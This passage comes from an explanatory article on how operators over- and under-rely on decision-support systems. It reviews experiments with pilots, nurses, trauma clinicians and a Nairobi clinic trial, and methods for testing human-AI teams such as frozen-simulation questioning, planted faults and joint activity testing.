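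The first case shows how the tool affected what pilots noticed. All 30 pilots went north of a line of storms. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it suggested, but only two of the 10 who sketched their own route chose the same one. Six of the sketchers flew further from the storm, a statistically significant difference between the groups. The sketchers had to choose each waypoint in turn. At one waypoint, they had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north, so they zoomed in on a map that showed the shorter leg passing close to the forecast storm. This prompted them to wonder whether the storm might move. The other pilots typically looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine.

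Both routes were reasonable in that case, so the extra caution brought no clear benefit. But pilots needed the same habit of asking whether the forecast might be wrong in the third case. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The term describes the outcome, but a designer can't tell from it which part of the tool to change. The important factor here was whether the tool led pilots to look closely at the risky leg.

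Pilots who sketched their own routes also made poor choices. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers went south of a storm into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers had never displayed the winds. All ten pilots with the automatic suggestion went north. In the third case, one sketcher went around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route would have. Another chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion, because he picked each waypoint separately and never compared the two directions as a whole.

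The fourth case, a storm near Dallas, involved competing goals. The northern route was slightly shorter, but the storm was moving slowly towards it. The southern route used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer. A third of the pilots thought the greater distance from the storm justified the extra fuel and time. Layton and colleagues found no objective way to say who was right, and they recommend letting people explore alternatives even when the computer offers a suggestion.

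### Nurses with misleading predictions

A recent experiment suggests that a recommendation can also lead people to make errors they would not have made alone. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe the experiment, which they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten real intensive-care cases from the past and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10.

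The study compared four displays. The first had no AI. The second showed the AI's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. The third had AI annotations that highlighted relevant data among the patient's vital signs, and the fourth had both.

Nurses scored better when they gave high ratings to patients who became emergencies and low ratings to those who did not. Nurses with AI performed 53% to 67% better than nurses without it when the AI's predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

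A fall of more than 100% is possible if the score measures how well nurses distinguish emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI, nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients. A fall of 100% would close that four-point gap, and a fall of 120% would reverse it, leaving nurses slightly more worried about the patients who were not in danger. This fits Morey and colleagues' report that nurses with misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

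The algorithm had trouble with some cases that nurses found easy without it. On those cases, nurses who saw its misleading predictions did worse than nurses working alone, even though in principle the nurses and the algorithm should have been able to make up for each other's errors.

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, so highlighting the relevant data did not protect nurses from wrong predictions. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect in both directions. Highlighting some of a patient's data can also mislead, because it reflects a judgment about what matters.

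Morey and colleagues' follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones and that the AI changed how they thought about the patients, rather than making them lazy. Nearly all the participants were students, though, and they were reading records instead of caring for patients at a bedside, where they could have checked on them again an hour later. The percentages are for the best and worst predictions, so they do not show the average effect of using the tool.

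### Advice after the first answer

Under-reliance was more common in an experiment on emergency medicine. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other qualified staff from six US health systems. They excluded one person's answers because of technical problems. Each participant watched 12 short simulations based on real cases of injured children and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice reported the findings for about a minute and a half, and participants then had up to 30 seconds to finish.

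Three of the simulations offered no AI support. In another three, a screen listed the findings as the voice reported them and marked the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the screen also showed a risk level and a recommendation on each of the two treatments after the voice finished. The researchers controlled the recommendations so that nine of the twelve each participant received were correct.

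Participants were significantly more likely to be right with information and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80). Information alone had an odds ratio of 1.26, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 1.98, so it may have helped or slightly harmed their decisions. The difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either. The experiment therefore supports providing both together, but it doesn't show that adding the recommendation helped.

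Most participants had already chosen an answer when the recommendation arrived. Correct recommendations led them to change 15 wrong answers to right ones, and incorrect recommendations led them to change only two right answers to wrong ones. But in 51 other instances, participants kept a wrong answer after seeing a correct recommendation. Answering early seems to have protected them from incorrect recommendations but also made them less likely to follow correct ones.

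Some participants valued a conflicting recommendation because it made them stop and think. Twelve ignored the recommendations, several because they thought such decisions depended on more than the system considered. Participants also worried about legal trouble if they overruled the system and turned out to be wrong, and one junior surgeon expected that overruling it would be harder for them than for a senior colleague.

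### Warnings that clinicians left unheeded

Clinicians in a trial in Nairobi also ignored much of the advice they received. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health. Penda gave about half its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which used a language model to review their notes as they wrote them. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell marked advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it but could then continue without changing anything.

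The researchers measured the share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran invisibly and recorded the warnings it would have given. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the warnings had made little difference. Penda's own review found that the red warnings were generally sound and that clinicians had practical reasons for ignoring them. Sometimes the software was too slow. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, and others had already explained a treatment and found it awkward to take back.

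Penda made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed each clinician how often they left warnings in place compared with their peers. The figure then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of visits from after the first month and found that clinicians with the tool had made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. During the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower, and the difference was not statistically significant.

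The warnings did identify riskier visits. Reviewers found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the final treatment warning was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. So the clinicians were often, but not always, wrong to ignore a red warning, and a green tick did not guarantee that the treatment was correct.

OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The reviewers judged written notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care. Two reviewers of the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but this difference could be due to chance, so it is not clear evidence of better care.

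### Criticising the operator's own answer

AI Consult is a critiquing system, which means it points out possible problems with an operator's answer only after the operator has given it. The operator first studies the case without advice, so the software cannot limit what they consider during that first review. When its criticism is wrong, the operator already has an answer to compare it with.

Of the remedies for over-reliance, critiquing has the strongest evidence from real work, because clinicians at Penda made fewer errors with it. The trauma experiment also gives it some support, since late advice led to few harmful changes. But neither study compared a critique with the same advice given first, so neither shows that the timing caused the benefit.

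The main drawback of delaying a recommendation, or of asking for a provisional answer first, is under-reliance. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier research in which either approach made people less likely to accept the recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The effect of timing also depends on how much time people have. In one study they describe, by Cao and others, people with more time were more willing to give up their first answer for the AI's. In another, by Swaroop and others, people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the recommendation came first. Neither study's participants were experts in the tasks. A pilot with seconds to act may have no time to form an answer before seeing the software's.

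### Information without a recommendation

A designer can also leave out the recommendation and use the software only to organise the information. This avoids giving operators an answer to fix on, and in the Mars-landing experiment, seeing the situation first made people less likely to follow wrong advice. But information alone had no clear benefit in the trauma experiment, and the nurses' annotations had the same good and bad effects as the prediction, only weaker. A display that selects information can also omit a fact the operator needs.

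Showing an explanation without a recommendation may help people more in the long run. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a study in which people making nutrition decisions learned from AI explanations alone, but learned nothing when a recommendation followed their own decision. An operator who learns the work this way should be better prepared when the planner fails, although the study did not test that.

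### Several options

Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should find the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. The pilot would have to look at the weather to decide between them, and might then notice a risk that is easy to miss with a single suggestion. They did not test this. In experiments, Behymer and colleagues found that people did better with several plans than with one, but those plans had accurate scores.

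Several options from one planner may all contain the same mistake, such as treating the forecast as certain. Layton and colleagues also warn that pilots may fixate on the routes they are given and miss a better one. Even having a second option is not always enough. In their third case, the pilots who chose the poor route had often worked out the better one themselves. They needed to ask the same question about both routes, such as what would happen if the storm moved 30 miles. A display could show the answers side by side.

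### Less assertive advice

Designers can also vary how forcefully the software presents its advice. Jalaeian and colleagues describe seven degrees of assertiveness, from taking control to doing nothing. The examples in the table's last column apply their scale to systems described here.

| Degree | What the technology does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Acts without the user's input | The 737 MAX software pushing the nose down |
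| Hard stop | Blocks the work until the user meets some condition | A drug order that cannot proceed without the patient's weight |
| Interrupting | Interrupts until the user acknowledges it | Penda's red alerts |
| Recommending | Suggests an action, filters information or asserts a conclusion | The automatic flight route; the nurses' risk percentage |
| Highlighting | Draws attention to what it rates as important | The nurses' annotations |
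| Displaying | Shows information without marking any of it as important | A plain weather map |
| Nothing | Shows nothing and does nothing | The software running invisibly for Penda's comparison group |

Jalaeian and colleagues advise using the least assertive form that will work, because forceful advice does more damage when it is wrong. The scale comes from a review of 120 articles and feedback from 21 practitioners, and they say their guidelines still need testing in practice. The nurse experiment fits their advice, since annotations alone had a weaker effect than predictions. But the effect was also weaker when the advice was good, so a less assertive display may lead operators to follow less bad advice but ignore more good advice.

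Penda's experience suggests a limit to this approach. In an earlier version of its tool, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then switched to automatic checks, with interruptions for the most serious concerns, but even these had little effect at first. Too many interruptions would have made matters worse, so during testing Penda relaxed the rule that triggered a red alert whenever part of a patient's history was missing. A warning's forcefulness should depend on how often it is right and how much harm missing it would cause.

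### When deferring gives better results

All of these remedies assume that the operator should check the advice. Someone could object that if the planner is accurate enough, checking does more harm than good. Let $p$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $c$ the share of wrong ones that the operator catches, and $f$ the share of right ones that the operator rejects by mistake. After rejecting a recommendation, the operator makes a decision that is right with probability $h$. Checking then beats always following the planner only if

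$$(1-p)\,c\,h > p\,f\,(1-h)$$

The left side is the success gained by replacing bad recommendations, and the right side is the success lost by replacing good ones.

An operator who catches half the mistakes of a planner that is right 97% of the time can still make the results worse by rejecting good recommendations. If the operator's own decisions are right 90% of the time, checking improves the results as long as the operator rejects fewer than about 14% of the good recommendations. If they are right only 48% of the time, the limit drops to about 1.4%, and few people are that selective. In the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, the best AI tool scored 97% and the human planners scored 48%, although the humans worked under unfavourable conditions.

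Other results are consistent with this. In the trauma experiment, a participant who waited for every recommendation and followed it would have been right 75% of the time. When recommendations were available, participants were right 64% of the time if they answered before the voice finished and 68% if they answered later. In the second flight-planning case, pilots who accepted the computer's route saved time and fuel. Anthropic's automatic check stopped many more dangerous commands than its human testers did.

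The formula counts every mistake equally, which is often unrealistic because a missed emergency may kill a patient, while a false alarm wastes a few minutes. If the nurses' gains and losses can be averaged, using the midpoints of the two ranges, they would perform better overall as long as fewer than about a third of the predictions were misleading. But a hospital's average score could improve while patients whose emergencies nurses would have recognised without help came to more harm.

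The value of $p$ also has to apply to the conditions the operator faces now. The flight planner's suggestions were good or acceptable in three of the four cases, but that didn't help a pilot facing the storm in the third. If storms like that one are rare, they barely affect a planner's overall accuracy, but the operator still has to recognise when one is ahead.

Similarly, $p$ cannot settle a disagreement about goals. In the fourth case, the pilots who flew south gave up three minutes and some fuel to stay farther from the storm. A computer that calculated both routes perfectly could have shown them exactly how much more time and fuel the southern route would take, but not whether the extra distance from the storm was worth it.

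## Testing whether operators can see the consequences

How often operators catch a planner's mistakes depends partly on what the interface lets them see, so designers need to measure how often they catch them before anyone relies on the system. Asking operators how well the system works for them is easy but unreliable. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. In Wright's first convoy experiment, participants rated the agent higher in conditions where they caught less of its bad advice.

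Average accuracy can also mislead. If a planner is right 95% of the time, an operator who approves everything will score 95% without looking at the screen. In *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, a 2022 review for the US Army, Roth, Klein and colleagues point out that a pilot can take the right action while completely misunderstanding the situation. They recommend measuring what operators noticed and understood in addition to their performance.

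### Questions during a frozen simulation

Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in the late 1980s. The experimenter stops a simulation at several points, blanks the screens and asks questions that the operator must answer from memory. The questions follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. For the airliner crew choosing between airports A and B, the experimenter might ask how much fuel is on board, which limit rules out airport A, and how much fuel will remain on landing at B. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulation.

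Freezing a simulation of the Strasbourg descent and questioning the crew would probably have exposed their mistake. If the more likely explanations of the mistake are right, the captain would have given a descent rate of about 800 feet a minute when the aircraft was descending at 3,300. But the method depends on asking the right questions, and an experimenter who never asks about terrain won't learn that a crew has lost track of it.

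SAGAT measures what operators remember, and an operator who can find a figure at a glance has little reason to memorise it. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers ask similar questions while the simulation keeps running. They first ask whether the operator is ready, then ask the question and time the correct answers. A quick, correct answer suggests that the information is easy to find, and the delay before the operator is ready gives a rough measure of workload. However, a question may alert the operator to something they would otherwise have missed.

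These methods also miss some problems. In SUMIT, an Army research programme, expert observers saw participants miss a threat because they were looking elsewhere, or overlook a message that one of their assets was under fire. According to Roth and colleagues, neither SPAM nor a self-rating questionnaire detected these lapses. Endsley's comparison of many studies found that self-ratings measure people's confidence in their awareness better than they measure the awareness itself. Eye tracking can show that someone looked at a reading but not that they understood it.

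### Predicting what an action will do

A more direct test is to ask operators to predict consequences. The experimenter shows them a recommended action, asks what it would lead to, and compares the answer with the simulated result. In the water tank example, letting in cold water has the side effect of lowering the temperature from 40 °C by two or three degrees. An operator who predicts no change in temperature has missed this, even if they go on to make a sensible decision.

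Roth and colleagues describe tasks in which people predict what an AI system would do in various situations. They also suggest asking participants afterwards what information the system uses and which situations it handles badly. Good answers don't guarantee good predictions about the work itself, since a pilot may know that a planner always picks the shortest route without realising that today's route crosses a storm.

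If the screen displays the predicted temperature, the operator only has to read it out. The experimenter should therefore also ask about consequences that the screen doesn't show, such as what would happen if the heater failed halfway through. It also helps to decide beforehand how accurate an answer must be. An error matters if it would change the operator's decision, which an error of half a degree may not do.

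### Planting faults in the recommendation

An operator may predict a consequence correctly and still approve a bad plan. Experimenters test the decision itself by making some recommendations wrong and recording how operators respond to both good and bad advice.

Some air traffic control studies have instead measured trust by the share of advice that people accept. This share can be the same whether they judge the advice well or badly. If four of 20 recommendations are wrong, a controller who accepts only the 16 good ones has the same 80% acceptance rate as one who accepts all four bad ones and 12 of the good ones.

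Roth and colleagues work through a test of an imaginary aid that recommends landing sites to a helicopter pilot who is picking up soldiers under fire. The aid works well in the easier scenarios, but the harder ones include events it can't handle. For example, the site comes under fire from a new direction two minutes before landing, or the pilot sees wires strung between two towers across the approach. The experimenters record whether and how quickly the pilot can redirect the aid or take over, and compare the landings with those made using ordinary displays.

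A new aid often changes both the display and the advice, so an improvement could come from either. Roth and colleagues suggest separating the two effects by comparing pilots who have only the new display, only the recommendations, or both.

Deciding how many faults to plant is difficult. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as half of the requests were in the experiment with four approval screens, participants may check more carefully than they would at work. If one in a hundred is wrong, a participant who judges 20 will probably see no faults. An experimenter can give each person one or two faults among many sound recommendations, but then needs more participants.

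### Joint activity testing

Researchers at Ohio State University have been developing a broader test, joint activity testing, since 2020. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as evaluating how well people and machines perform together as the challenge increases. For a system that gives recommendations, the steps are:

1. Choose realistic cases, from routine to very difficult.
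2. Vary how well the machine performs on them, from good to mediocre to poor. Some easy cases should come with bad advice and some hard ones with good advice, or nobody will be able to tell whether a poor result is due to the case or the advice.
3. Measure the decisions that operators reach with the machine, and compare them with decisions on the same cases without it.
4. Plot the joint results against the machine's performance instead of averaging them.

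In this invented example, pilots choose airports for 100 diverted flights. Display 1 shows only the planner's recommendation, and display 2 also shows the latest runway notices.

| Planner's advice | Cases | Correct with no planner | Correct with display 1 | Correct with display 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 | 64 | 76 | 73 |
| Mediocre | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Badly wrong | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
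| All cases | 100 | 80 | 89 | 89 |

Both displays raise the average from 80% to 89%. But when the advice is badly wrong, pilots with display 1 choose correctly in only one case out of five, compared with four out of five without the planner. Suppose a wrong choice causes a delay in the first two rows and a landing on a runway that is too short in the third. Display 1 reduces the delays from 19 to 7 but increases the dangerous landings from one to four. Display 2 reduces the delays to 10 and leaves the dangerous landings at one.

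If the results are plotted against the quality of the advice, the pilots without a planner form a flat line at 80%. The line for display 1 rises from 20% to 95%, while the line for display 2 rises only from 80% to 91%. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls such plots Joint Performance Graphs and presents them as a way to identify brittleness. The nurses who did much better with accurate predictions and much worse with misleading ones would produce a steep line like the one for display 1.

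Morey and Rayo hope to use the results to anticipate how a system will respond to untested situations. A steep line is a good reason to expect trouble when the advice gets worse. It is much less informative about a new kind of failure, which people might find easier or harder to notice than those tested.

Testing people and machines separately and combining the scores may give the wrong answer, though it would be cheaper. *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems* (Singh, 2025) presented simulations involving hidden bombs in which the human-AI systems performed outside the range suggested by the expected best and worst cases. Using a larger map with the same density of bombs also greatly changed how some systems compared with others.

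Morey and colleagues acknowledge that joint testing is slow and expensive and requires expertise. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) would mostly reserve its most demanding level of evaluation for systems close to deployment. Morey and colleagues want simpler joint tests much earlier, before changes to the system become too expensive. They also warn against simply fixing each failure a test reveals, because no test covers everything and a fix can create new problems. They would rather use the results to help operators recognise and recover from failures nobody expected.

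### Reviewing a display against heuristics

Experts can look for problems before any operator tries the system. In a heuristic review, they compare a design with a list of general principles. Jalaeian and colleagues propose fourteen heuristics for technology that shares work with people, grouped by the kind of thinking each one supports.

| Kind of thinking | Heuristic | What the technology should do |
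|---|---|---|
| Detecting events | D1. Distinguishable signals | Make important signals stand out from the background and from one another |
| | D2. Emergent patterns | Arrange data so that events, including unexpected ones, form visible patterns |
| Making sense of them | S3. Real-world complexity | Show the relations that matter, with more context where the work is uncertain |
| | S4. Data in context | Put current values beside past, expected and related ones |
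| Adapting | A5. Minimum assertiveness | Avoid interrupting or steering people more than necessary |
| | A6. Deferring to people | Let users take full control |
| | A7. Adjustable involvement | Leave users the time and means to do more or less of the work |
| Shifting perspective | P8. Big picture and details | Show both at once |
| | P9. Moving between views | Show how different views relate, so users keep their bearings |
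| Coordinating | C10. Global explanations | Explain how the automation generally works and when it fails |
| | C11. Local explanations | Explain its decision in the present case |
| | C12. Clear modes | Show the current mode, what it does and what will change it |
| | C13. Predictable behaviour | Let users anticipate what the automation will do |
| | C14. Visible misalignment | Reveal where the automation is out of step with the world, even if it cannot tell |

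The example for S4 is a marathon runner in hospital, whose resting heart rate may be low enough to keep setting off an alarm. If the display also showed the runner's normal rate, staff could see that the alarm's threshold was wrong for this patient.

A reviewer would probably score the A320's descent display badly on at least three counts. The letters naming the mode were small (C12), "-33" and "-3.3" were easy to confuse (D1), and no side view compared the descent with the planned path (S4). These flaws are easier to identify after the accident. The heuristics can also conflict, because explanations, context and details take up space and may make an important signal harder to see.

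Jalaeian and colleagues began with requirements drawn from their literature review. Eight practitioners tried a first version of the heuristics on five designs in realistic settings, and the researchers revised the heuristics in response. Thirteen other practitioners then each evaluated two technologies, rating every heuristic from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied). They explained their ratings and commented on the wording, and the researchers revised the heuristics again. The practitioners in each round had from one year to well over a decade of design or human-factors experience.

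This process could show whether designers understood the heuristics and found them practical. It did not test whether operators make better decisions with displays that score well, and Jalaeian and colleagues say the heuristics still need empirical evaluation. Experts could score several displays, and researchers could then test whether operators catch more planted faults with the higher-scoring ones. Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that a technology that does well on the heuristics probably still isn't ready without tests of people and AI together.

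### Evaluating whole systems with few operators

Operators use a complete interface, so designers also need to test all its parts together. In *Interface Design for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles*, Behymer (2017) evaluated the interface for IMPACT, which includes the Plan Comparison Chart. The designers had studied how base defence experts and vehicle operators work, and had applied ecological interface design principles. Eight participants each used 12 simulated unmanned vehicles to help defend a base.

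The two-by-two experiment compared the IMPACT interface with a baseline interface on missions of two levels of complexity. Each participant completed all four combinations in hour-long trials. Participants performed better with IMPACT and preferred it. Because everyone used both interfaces, differences in ability between participants could not explain the result. But the interfaces differed in more than one feature, so the overall comparison cannot show which features helped.

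TECUMSA, a later system, was designed to let one person, such as an air mission commander, direct several crewed and uncrewed aircraft. A 2022 doctoral dissertation at Wright State University on the system treats observability and directability as design principles. The operator could hand continuous control tasks to the automation by calling a "play", as in American football. Across two evaluations, 15 Army aviators used TECUMSA for several hours of simulated air assault missions. The dissertation describes which features helped them understand the situation in relation to their goals, and lessons from three years of repeated design and testing.

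Small groups are good at revealing common problems. If a confusing symbol misleads one operator in three, there is a 96% chance that at least one of eight participants will have trouble with it. If it misleads one in 20, the chance is only 34%. Eight people can also provide good evidence of a large, consistent benefit. If two interfaces were equally good, all eight participants would do better with the same one less than 1% of the time. A split of at least seven to one would happen about 7% of the time.

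It is much harder to show that a dangerous mistake is rare. Suppose 15 aviators each face one planted fault and all of them catch it. Even if aviators missed 18% of such faults on average, a group of 15 would catch every fault about one time in 20. Most of Ohio State's joint testing projects have had 20 to 30 participants. The nurse experiment had 462, partly because the researchers made it part of a university course.

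### Effects that change with use

Even a large experiment can mislead if each person uses the system only once, because operators may later learn where a planner fails or stop reading its display. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

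They separate four effects. In an example with invented figures, an airline measures how often its dispatchers choose the right route during the sixth month of a trial.

| Dispatchers' use of the planner | Correct choices in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Received it for the first time in month six | 80% |
| Had it for all six months | 72% |
| Had it for five months, then lost it | 66% |

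The immediate effect is a gain of 10 percentage points, from 70% to 80%. The habituation effect is the difference between using the planner regularly and using it for the first time, here a loss of 8 points. Together they make up the global effect, the difference between always having the planner and never having it:

$$72 - 70 = (80 - 70) + (72 - 80) = 2$$

A one-session study would measure roughly the 10-point gain, but after six months the airline would gain only 2 points. The skilling effect compares dispatchers who have lost the planner with those who never had it. Here it is a loss of 4 points, which suggests that using the planner weakened the dispatchers' own judgment.

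Habituation can also be positive. A planner might confuse operators at first and help them later, in which case a one-session study would make it look worse than it is. Training could then get operators past the initial confusion before they use the planner in real work.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. Some people have the algorithm throughout, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. A trial with five periods has ten such schedules, so it needs at least ten people and preferably many more. If a researcher only wants to measure the global effect, it is more efficient to give half the people the algorithm throughout and the other half none.

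Another common design shows the advice in randomly chosen cases. With even odds, each dispatcher sees it about half the time, so nobody gets as used to it as a daily user would. Advice from earlier cases may also influence the decisions that dispatchers make without it. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the estimated benefit when people gradually come to rely too much on an algorithm or start to ignore its alerts.

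The four effects do not show why behaviour changed. The 8-point loss could mean that dispatchers had started to approve everything or to ignore the planner. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews, and planted faults would also help to distinguish these explanations.

Their method assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. If a supplier updates a planner halfway through, operators may keep looking for its old mistakes and miss new ones. Roth and colleagues recommend re-evaluating AI systems regularly, since their behaviour can change.
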